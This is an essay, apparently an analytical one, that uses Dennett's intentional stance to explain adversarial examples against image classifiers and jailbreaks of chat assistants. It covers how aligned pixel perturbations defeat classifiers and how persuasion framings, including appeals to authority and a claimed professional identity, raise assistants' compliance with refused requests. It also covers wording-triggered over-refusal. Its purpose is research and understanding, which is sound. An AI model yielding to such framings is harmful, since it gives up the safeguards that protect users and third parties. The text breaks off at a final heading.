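# Adversarial Examples and Jailbreaks as Failures of Goal-Level Prediction

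## Three ways of predicting a system, and two kinds of input that mislead us

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, decides what beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and works out what it would do next given those beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method and spent much of his career defending it. People use it on one another constantly. For example, if a friend wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, we expect the friend to go there.

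Many people now also use the intentional stance, or goal-level prediction, on artificial neural networks. Someone who gives an image-recognition program a photograph of a dog expects the answer "dog" because they assume the program aims to name what the picture shows. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime expects a refusal because they assume the chatbot aims to avoid harm. These predictions usually come true, but two kinds of input make them fail. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong output. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a trained assistant comply with a request it would normally refuse.

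### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained three stances with the example of a person who wants to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

From the physical stance, the person would start with the state of the machine and the laws of nature, and trace the effects of the typed-in move through the circuits until a reply came out on paper. This assumes nothing about what the machine is for, and in principle it always works, but in practice there are too many variables to trace. Dennett observed that people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a computer that is unplugged or full of flood water. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction.

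To use the design stance, a predictor must know the machine's program, or at least its functional parts and what each one does, and assume that every part does its job. The predictor can choose how finely to divide the machine, from routines that generate strategies and routines that test their consequences down to transistors and switches. At any of these levels, the predictor ignores what the parts are made of and what condition they are in. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from a glance at the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

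From the intentional stance a predictor can do without both the program and the circuits. The predictor needs instead

- the machine's goals and their relative weight (checkmate, winning pieces, defence),
- the constraints, meaning the rules and the current position,
- the information the machine has, including any misinformation.

We then predict the move that would be most rational given all that. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good (Dennett wrote "optimal"). The method seldom singles out one move, but it narrows the options a great deal, since perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

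Which stance to take toward a chess computer depends on what you want from it. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to the opponent, the design stance to the redesigner and the physical stance to the repairman. The opponent has to reply within minutes, and even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. A redesigner who wants to fix a weak endgame has to know which routine produces it, and can't learn that from a list of the machine's goals. The repairman has a machine that no longer runs, and neither its goals nor its program explain why. Because the choice of stance is practical, one person can play all three roles without contradiction.

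Intentional predictions are convenient, but they can fail in more ways than design-stance predictions. Both fail if a part breaks, but an intentional prediction can also fail when every part works and the design has a flaw. Suppose a chess program has an error in how it counts exchanges, so that it gives away its queen in one dull-looking type of position. An opponent reasoning about checkmate and material would not predict this. Dennett called such cases "short-circuit falsifications" and held that they are in principle unpredictable from the intentional stance. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks seem to be good candidates for the label, though we should not assume that all of them fit it.

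### Networks, classifiers and assistants

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account, in which these strengths are called weights and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in response to the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

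This changes what the lower two stances can offer. For a network, the physical stance means computing through the weights and the activations, which are the values that the units take on for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can do this exactly by running the network, but running it gives them little beyond the output, and no rule that a person could apply to the next input. The design stance offers less than it did for the chess computer, whose programmers knew what each routine was for. A network's developers know its general layout and the objective they trained it on, but they have to find out afterwards what the individual parts do, if they find out at all. People still take a coarse design stance. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short essay on how people explain AI systems, gives the example of someone who remarks that GPT is "just" a text predictor. The remark accurately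 describes what the developers built the model to do, but the word "just" also implies that no other stance would predict anything more, and that claim needs its own defence.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign".

A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on how to respond to users, which has usually included refusal training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional form used for ChatGPT, which teaches the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. Intent is hard to infer from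 a prompt, and *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's summary of that work, acknowledges that the approach struggles with questions that have both innocent and dangerous uses. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, and so judges the output more than the request. Users can still make almost the same goal-level prediction, that the assistant will help unless helping would do harm.

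### How the two predictions fail

A classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat". An attacker then changes each pixel value by too little for the eye to register, and the classifier labels the new picture "toaster", though the two pictures look identical. This is the purest form of adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term more broadly, as any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Its cases include stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs, and people whom a security system misidentified when they wore glasses. Glasses are easy to see, but they seem to have no bearing on who somebody is.

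Getting an assistant to insult you is a harmless example of a jailbreak. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classic techniques of human persuasion would get an older OpenAI model to do things it was supposed to decline. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that they had picked fairly minor guardrails, such as the one against calling the user a jerk. They kept the request the same but changed the wording around it, for instance by appealing to authority or to an earlier commitment, and compliance rose sharply. That study was preliminary, but the same group has since run a more rigorous version on three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Across 126,000 conversations, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues,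 2026) found that persuasion raised compliance in these models too.

Wording can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines requests that models refuse because the wording resembles that of harmful requests in the safety training, with the harmful part removed. When the researchers rephrased these requests to be less like the training examples, the models refused them less often. If the assistant's aim were simply to avoid harm, it should treat a harmless request the same way in either phrasing, so the same goal-level prediction failed here even without an attack.

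We ordinarily predict that the classifier will name what is pictured and that the assistant will refuse to do harm. Both predictions fail on inputs that give a human observer no warning, because the altered photograph looks ordinary and the extra wording seems irrelevant to whether the request is harmful. The output changes even though an agent with the goals we attributed to the system would have no reason to respond differently.

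A predictor might accept this as an occasional miss, which any simple method will have, or might revise the attributed beliefs and goals until they fit the behaviour. Such a revision seems plausible for persuasion, since people also give way to authority. It is much harder to see what beliefs or goals would make "toaster" a sensible answer for a classifier. When no revision works, the predictor has to drop the intentional stance for that case and predict from the system's design or mechanism instead.

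*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) points out that if a system behaves as if it had a certain goal, we can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in novel situations, including those that nobody can test thoroughly in advance. This is much of the reason goal-level prediction is attractive for AI safety. Its failures matter because attackers search among those same untested inputs.

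### Does a classifier have goals at all?

One objection is that a classifier is not an agent. It only turns an array of numbers into a label, and it has no plans and nothing at stake. If it never made sense to describe a classifier in terms of goals, then an adversarial example reveals a faulty program, not a failure of goal-level prediction.

Dennett defined intentional systems as things whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. The definition doesn't require that they really have beliefs and desires, and he added that someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will do the same calculation and get the same prediction. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends the term to any system that people can predict this way, "whatever its innards". *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends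 that researchers stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information they have.

Everything would pass that test if it were applied loosely, as Dennett recognised. In *True Believers* he considered the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. The lectern still doesn't qualify, because the attribution adds no predictive power. We already knew that it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to match. With a classifier, the attribution does add predictive power. Someone who knows nothing about its weights can look at a photograph that the network has never processed, decide what it shows, and predict the label correctly most of the time.

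A better reply for the objector is that the design stance yields the same prediction more simply. *Making the "stance" explicit* argues that describing a thermometer as "wanting" to track the temperature is needlessly complicated when tracking the temperature is simply its function. Likewise, we could just say that the classifier's function is to name pictures. The two descriptions seem interchangeable when the labels are correct, but they differ in what they predict about mistakes. An agent that aims to name what is pictured, and has only the picture to go on, should go wrong when the picture is dark or blurred, or when a husky really does look like a wolf. Users expect such errors. A bare statement of function gives no indication of where errors will occur. The altered cat photograph is sharp and well lit, with all the evidence still in it, yet the classifier mislabels it, so even this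 thin attribution of a goal gave a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

Dennett's thermostat example helps explain what "thin" means. He was willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but he thought these beliefs had very little content. The same device connected to a different sensor could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat in any rich sense. They would be if the thermostat had more ways of learning about the room and acting on it. A classifier's states have somewhat more content than the thermostat's, since its weights suit pictures and would be useless for running a train. But pixels are its only contact with the world, and it can only output a label.

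We can attribute more to assistants, including beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable language models behave coherently enough for us to predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them, which did not work reliably for early models. The paper adds that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. We don't need to settle that question to predict what the models will do.

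Goals are harder to determine than beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. An observer can assume that a dog has basic drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's drives are in dispute, so the observer has to guess its goals and beliefs together, and several guesses may predict its behavior equally well. So when an assistant gives in to a jailbreak, the failed prediction does not show by itself whether the user was wrong about the assistant's goal or about how it would interpret the request.

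## How a goal-level prediction is made and when it has failed

Put a mouse where it can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another, and almost anyone can predict which way it will run. Dennett used this example because the prediction requires no knowledge of mouse brains or maze experiments. It takes four steps:

1. Attribute beliefs. The mouse can see both holes, so it believes that there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right.
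2. Attribute goals. It wants to eat, and it wants to stay away from the cat.
3. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. It would go right.
4. Compare this with what the mouse does.

The first two steps take most of the skill, and *True Believers* gives rules for both. The rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but we don't credit them with a belief about it, because they don't care. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget things, and it leaves out false ones. To attribute a false belief, the predictor must explain how the system came by it, perhaps through an illusion, a failing memory or somebody's lie, and most of that explanation will consist of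 true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

The predictor attributes goals in much the same way as beliefs. It starts with basic goals, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. Strange or self-destructive goals need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Speech makes very specific goals possible. A restaurant customer can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but nobody could attribute that desire to a creature that can't speak.

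In the third step, the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the evidence requires. Without some assumption of this kind, the predictor could not use the mouse's beliefs and goals to work out where it will go, because the mouse might know about the cat, want to avoid it and walk towards it anyway.

The steps are so short for image classifiers and assistants that people hardly notice taking them. The first is especially easy to miss because a sharp photograph or plainly worded request seems to contain all the information the system needs.

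### What to change when the prediction fails

If the mouse runs towards the cat, at least one of the first three steps went wrong, but we can't tell which from the run alone. Dennett observed that people look for the fault in a regular order. They first adjust the information they think the person had. If a man ignored a warning, they suppose that he didn't hear it or doesn't know English. Next they adjust the weights of his goals, and perhaps conclude that he cares less about his safety than they had thought. They doubt that he is rational only if this fails. In extreme cases they stop predicting from beliefs and goals, and if they have seen enough of his behaviour they may fall back on what Dennett called "a species of design stance". His example was an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. The attendant stops reasoning with the patient and relies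 on known patterns of response.

This order makes sense because a missing piece of information changes one premise and leaves the rest of the prediction intact, whereas the assumption of rationality is what connects beliefs and goals to action. A predictor can also abandon this assumption gradually. Suppose a creature draws the obvious conclusion from "if A then B" and "A" when the subject is food, but not when the subject is the weather. The predictor can give it a separate rule of inference for each subject, but every added rule makes the next prediction more laborious and less certain. A predictor with enough of these rules is really consulting a list of the creature's known responses and has dropped the intentional stance.

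Attributed beliefs and goals are also hard to correct separately. If a man stands under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. A predictor can therefore make any single act look rational by changing either the belief or the goal. Dennett thought that this circularity is resolved in the long run because people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. In practice, we look at what else the man does. If he stands under the tree on dry days too, rain has little to do with why he stands there.

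All these repairs are made after the prediction has failed. Even a careful predictor can't use the intentional stance to foresee a short-circuit falsification, such as the chess program's loss of its queen, because the premises of a goal-level prediction include only the goals, the constraints and the information, not flaws in the design. An opponent who has seen the program throw away its queen before may well expect it to do so again, but that expectation is based on the program's record and could not have been derived from its goals.

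### Ordinary mistakes

We often explain people's mistakes by their beliefs together with some failure of reasoning or memory. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, gave the example of a neighbourhood boy who sells him lemonade and hands back two cents too little. We assume that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he is a cheat or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. Similarly, an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have slipped in a hand calculation, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. Dennett's intentional stance treats the agent as ideally rational, and an ideally rational agent has no such failures. Stich concluded that the stance, as Dennett defined it, does not allow for these everyday explanations.

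Stich offered Dennett two possible replies, a hard line and a soft line, and was satisfied with neither. On the hard line, we can't describe people in terms of beliefs where their reasoning fails. That would make nonsense of much ordinary conversation and of the field of psychology that studies how people's reasoning departs from logic. Stich (1985) separately defended those psychologists against philosophers who held that no experiment could demonstrate human irrationality. On the soft line, there is a family of imperfect intentional stances, each with its own specified defects of memory or inference, and we find out by experiment which one fits a given person. Stich preferred the soft line but thought it made the ideal of rationality unnecessary. In his view, we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves.

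Dennett had already considered something like the soft line in 1971 and was wary of it. Suppose that in some group of weak chess players the average game contains three illegal moves that neither side notices. We would say that they play ordinary chess and sometimes break its rules, not that they play a variant that permits three illegal moves per game. Dennett thought that building an allowance for error into a theory of belief would be the same mistake, confusing the norm that people follow with what they get away with.

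Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied to Stich by adding details to the lemonade stand example. The boy's sign asks for 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy returns 11 cents. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised and hand over the other two cents, because we assume he believed he gave the right change and wanted to do so. Goal-level prediction works for nearly everything around the mistake, but what he believed when he made it is much less clear. He may have got the subtraction wrong, misremembered his own price or picked up the wrong coins, and his other beliefs and desires need not determine which. Dennett also declined to define rationality as perfect consistency, or as believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, so someone can make an occasional arithmetic mistake and still count as rational.

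Stich seems to be right that, with familiar mistakes, we doubt a person's reasoning before we attribute strange beliefs to them. But Dennett has a good answer about where our knowledge of such mistakes comes from. In a footnote that Stich quotes, he accepts that a chess player may say, "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." He calls this a loose generalisation about human weakness, which somebody has to have noticed first, and adds that anyone who gave it rigorous support would turn it into a design-stance or physical-stance prediction.

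Stich thought that belief talk works for mistakes we can imagine making ourselves, but he also described one that we can't. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. If he doesn't, he can't excuse himself by saying that he had memorised the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it just never occurred to him to give the order. We would look for a hidden motive or a missed fact, as Dennett said. When a neural network calls a sharp photograph of a cat a toaster, its mistake is much more like Otto's than the boy's, so the everyday tolerance for error that Stich defended is of little help with it.

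Comparing a system with ourselves may also be the wrong method when the system is very unlike us. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father discussing a technical distinction in philosophy. The child correctly supposes that his father has beliefs about it that the child himself could not express. If attributing a belief meant finding the words we would use in the same state, the child's thought would contradict itself. People may be in the child's position with an image classifier that responds to regularities humans can't see.

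### Patterns with exceptions

The dispute with Stich is about how irrational a believer can be. Another question for a predictor is how often a description can be wrong and still be worth using. Dennett (1991) addressed this question in *Real Patterns* with six small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. One program generated them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which made a series of black squares that he called bar code. Random noise then changed some of the dots. The noise was slight in one picture and so heavy in another that no trace of the squares remained.

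Listing the dots one at a time transmits such a picture in 900 bits. If the squares are fairly clean, a shorter message is "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

How much shorter it is depends on the number of exceptions. Suppose that each dot has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. Information theory then gives the average cost of listing the exceptions in the most efficient code as about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

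*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

| Error rate | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 53% |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 19% |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | none |

These figures leave out the small, fixed number of bits needed to describe the bar code itself. At 25% noise, three dots in four still fit the pattern, but the description saves less than a fifth of the bits. At 50%, a dot is as likely to break the pattern as to fit it, so the list of exceptions is as long as the picture and no pattern remains. The savings also depend on how the exceptions are encoded. Listing them by number, as in the example above, takes about ten bits each, so that method stops saving anything at roughly 90 exceptions, or 10% noise.

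Beliefs and goals give a compact way to predict behaviour. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but it would be hopeless to work this out from the light entering their eyes and the signals in their nerves. Goal-level prediction saves so much work that it is useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

Dennett used two gamblers to illustrate that how many mistakes to accept is partly a matter of taste. Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects a certain error rate and takes the odds accordingly. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as random, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he gets just as rich by making more bets, with much less work than Brown on each prediction. Dennett thought both patterns could be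 real. The better choice depends on how quickly someone needs an answer, how much effort they can spare and how dangerous the errors are.

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that this notion of a pattern is too weak to show that beliefs are real, because Dennett never explains how the pattern relates to the physical structures underneath. That is a serious objection to a theory of what beliefs are, but someone who only wants to predict can point to Jones's winnings, at least as long as the bets continue as they have so far.

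### Excuses for a failed prediction

Dennett then had Jones and Brown interpret a person called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her behaviour well. On one occasion, however, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. Dennett said that even if she does, this does "not necessarily" show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. A closer look at the moments before her death would have favoured Brown, but Dennett said that anyone who had gone into such detail earlier would already have dropped to the design or physical stance.

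This argument holds only if both interpretations are compact and reliable over the long run, and if their successes and failures show no pattern that either man could use to improve. If Jones were wrong whenever Ella had slept badly, he could no longer call those cases noise and would have to change his account of her.

Jones might also refuse to admit the miss and keep changing the beliefs he attributes to Ella until his prediction looks right. He could say that she didn't believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and that she made that mistake because of some other false belief. Dennett called this "Pickwickian explosion". Each false belief requires another to explain it, and none of them helps predict anything else Ella did. Dennett thought one way to show that an interpretation is wrong was to force its defender into such explanations.

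The dots give a rough measure of when a repair has become an excuse. In the picture with 1% noise, listing nine exceptions takes 73 bits, or about eight bits each. If an addition to the pattern takes 40 bits to state, it has to account for six of the nine before it saves anything. An addition that covers only the exception that prompted it makes the description longer. Beliefs have no length in bits, so nobody can do this sum for Ella, but a good repair should still explain behaviour besides the act that prompted it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar demand in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, where he argued that we should use concepts such as belief only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

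### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The percentage of errors that Jones allows for is his noise budget. People who use goal-level prediction always have one, though they seldom put a number on it. Dennett once did when he offered to bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if he asked them what seven times five is. The rest might mishear him, be difficult or make a slip of the tongue.

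Such a budget holds only for inputs as they normally come. Suppose Jones is betting on the picture with 1% noise. He always bets on bar code, and he is confident enough to risk 50 dollars on each dot to win one. Over a hundred dots drawn at random, he can expect to win 99 times and lose once, for a profit of 49 dollars. Now suppose Brown knows where the nine exceptions are and can choose which dots they bet on. He picks those nine, and Jones loses all nine bets and 450 dollars, even though his rule is still right for 99% of the dots in the picture.

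The general case is no more complicated. Let *e* be the error rate on normal inputs, and suppose that an opponent supplies a fraction *q* of all inputs and always picks one on which the prediction fails. The overall error rate is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

If the opponent supplies everything, *q* is 1 and every prediction is wrong, however small *e* was. Undefended image classifiers come close to this limit under attack. A much smaller *q* is enough to wipe out Jones's profit. At his odds, he breaks even with one loss in 51 bets, or about 2%, so Brown only has to choose about one bet in a hundred.

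A lower error rate offers less protection against an opponent than one might expect, because it measures how often failing inputs turn up by themselves and is a poor measure of how hard they are to find on purpose. If a prediction fails on one normal input in a million, the opponent still needs to find only one failing input. Random search would take about a million attempts on average, but an opponent who knows something about how the system works doesn't have to search at random.

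Animals show the same weakness. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. The prediction that it will follow its mother is therefore very reliable, unless someone arranges for it to see something else first. Dennett remarked that we say the duckling "believes" this thing is its mother only in scare quotes, because its behaviour is so inflexible. He expected natural selection to make creatures roughly rational, but he claimed only that they would respond appropriately to some of the more common kinds of event in their environment. Training gives a network a similarly limited guarantee, since it corrects the network's errors on the examples that developers supply. Fodor and Lepore argue that if the case for mostly true beliefs rests on evolution, whether a creature's beliefs are mostly true is an empirical question. For both ducklings and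 classifiers, the answer also depends on who chooses the inputs.

Chosen inputs also undermine the defence that Jones used in Ella's case. He could call his miss noise because he couldn't tell when the next one would come. If an attacker can produce misses on demand, the misses follow a pattern that the attacker has found. Someone sorting holiday photographs may reasonably ignore this, since nobody has a motive to attack an album, but someone screening faces at a border can't. A predictor who knows that an attack is under way might do better to take the intentional stance towards the attacker and expect whatever output the attacker wants. That can work well, but it relies on the attacker's goals rather than the classifier's.

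### Four outcomes

After a goal-level prediction fails, the predictor can end up in one of four positions. The example of the mouse that ran towards the cat illustrates all four.

- A new belief repairs the prediction. The mouse had not noticed the cat, because the cat was in shadow. If so, it should run the other way once the light is on.
- A new goal repairs it. The mouse's young are in the hole behind the cat, and she wants to reach them more than she wants to be safe. She should then go the same way even with the cat in full view and no cheese anywhere.
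- The predictor tolerates the miss as noise. Mice occasionally bolt in odd directions. This is reasonable if such misses are rare and cheap, if they show no usable pattern, and if nobody is choosing the inputs.
- Only an ad hoc repair is available. The mouse took the cat for a cushion, because of something about the carpet, and tomorrow's failure will need a different story. Here the predictor should drop the intentional stance and look at how the mouse works.

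The first two repairs, revising the assumed belief and revising the assumed goal, are easy to confuse after a single failure because either can explain the same behavior, but an experiment can often separate them. Suppose an assistant refuses a question about dangerous doses of a drug, then answers it when the user claims to be a nurse. It may have believed the claim, or it may defer to anyone who claims a profession. The predictor can repeat the request with clear evidence that the claim is false. If the assistant now refuses, it probably believed the claim the first time, and revising the belief was the right repair. If it still answers, the predictor should try a goal such as deference to authority, and check whether the assistant also answers a supposed police officer or professor. If it answers only the supposed nurse, and only when the prompt contains one particular phrase, neither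 repair has worked.

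## How an imperceptible change alters a classifier's answer

Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes that include cats, dogs, trucks and ships. A classifier receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each number normally takes one of 256 brightness levels, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who changes every number by 8/255 moves each one by eight levels. People can hardly see the difference, if they see it at all, but it is enough to change an ordinary classifier's label for practically any photograph.

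### The formal condition and robust accuracy

Let *x* be a photograph, *y* its correct class and *δ* the list of changes to its values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard condition for a successful attack, which has two parts:

- arg max p(*class* | *x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*: the class with the highest probability in the network's output is a wrong one.
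- ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*: the size of the change stays within a fixed limit.

Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The most common measure for CIFAR-10 is the largest change to any single value, with a limit of 8/255, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values as long as none moves by more than eight levels. This limit is a substitute for asking people whether they can see a difference. It is easy to check, but it excludes visible changes such as altered stop signs and unusual glasses.

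A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share for which no change within the limit produces a wrong label. This second standard is very strict because the network fails on a photograph if it mislabels even one altered version within the limit. Each value can move to any of about 17 levels, so there are roughly 10^3,780 pictures within the limit around a single photograph.

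Nobody can check that many pictures, so researchers run a set of strong attack algorithms, usually AutoAttack, and count the photographs on which all of them fail. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these did not. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists several networks whose scores fell for this reason. One score dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% under a stronger attack, and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

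The leaderboard also includes a network trained in the ordinary way, with no defence. The goal-level prediction is right on 94.78% of ordinary test pictures (the network's clean accuracy) and on none under attack (a robust accuracy of 0%).

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. A 2018 network trained this way has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The current leader, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. An attacker who can adjust every photograph raises this network's error rate from about 6% to at least 26%, which is much better than 100% but still more than most people would accept.

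Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators. They didn't use adversarial training. The network starts each run from a random internal state, so they had to test it with a different version of AutoAttack. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

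Making a network robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, and their average robust accuracy was 53.44%.

### Many small changes that add up

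Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the problem in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one series of photographs, a leading classifier of the time labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

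Szegedy and colleagues also compared random changes to images of handwritten digits with changes chosen to fool a network. Chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

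Early explanations blamed the extreme irregularity of what deep networks compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite, that networks are too simple in one respect. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker changes the input by *δ*, the score changes by

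*w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + … + *wₙδₙ*.

Suppose the attacker can change each value by at most *ε*. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every value with a negative weight by *ε*. Every change then adds to the score, which rises by a total of *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of values.

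For a CIFAR-10 photograph, take 3,072 weights that all have a size of 0.1, some positive and some negative, and a limit of 8/255. The aligned changes shift the score by

3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

Now suppose that each value moves by the same amount, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. Each term is still about 0.003 in size, but roughly half of the terms are negative and most of the total cancels out. The typical shift (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is only

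√3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 0.17.

Aligned changes therefore have about 55 times as much effect as random changes of the same size. If "cat" leads the next class by 2 points, an attacker can erase the lead by moving each value less than two brightness levels. To do the same, random changes of eight levels would have to shift the score by more than eleven times their typical amount, which in practice never happens. Random changes would typically shift the score by 9.6 only if each value moved by about 1.7, which is impossible because values range from 0 to 1. The grain in an ordinary photograph is harmless because it is unrelated to the classifier's weights and its effects on the score mostly cancel.

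The gap between aligned and random changes widens in larger pictures, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, has 150,528 values, so aligned changes have almost 390 times the effect of random ones.

A goal-level prediction is the same for both altered photographs, because both still plainly show a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues described this expectation, writing that it is "not rational" for a classifier to respond differently when every change is too small for the camera or file format to record. The harmful changes differ from the harmless ones only in their signs, which match the signs of the weights.

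Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers build deep networks, though nonlinear overall, from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. To test the idea, they treated each network as linear near a given picture and changed every value by the same small amount, in the direction that this approximation predicted would do most harm. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the network on pictures altered this way, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training it on pictures with random changes of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates at 86% to 90%. This fits the arithmetic, since random changes seldom come close to the worst case.

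The strict form of the linear argument has not held up. Many modern networks consist of a great number of linear pieces joined together, and if the argument were exactly right, the whole path from a picture to its adversarial version should lie within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these paths cross many pieces, and more than paths in random directions do. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks that take many small steps, rechecking the direction after each, work better than a single large step. In a linear system the best direction would never change, so the extra steps would gain nothing.

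These findings don't refute the basic arithmetic, because small changes can still add up across neighbouring pieces that slope in roughly similar directions. The success of single-step attacks suggests that they often do. But the linear argument takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces a network that responds so strongly to changes that mean nothing to people. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can in principle compute a function that resists such changes, but that ordinary training never requires it to.

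### Features that share dimensions

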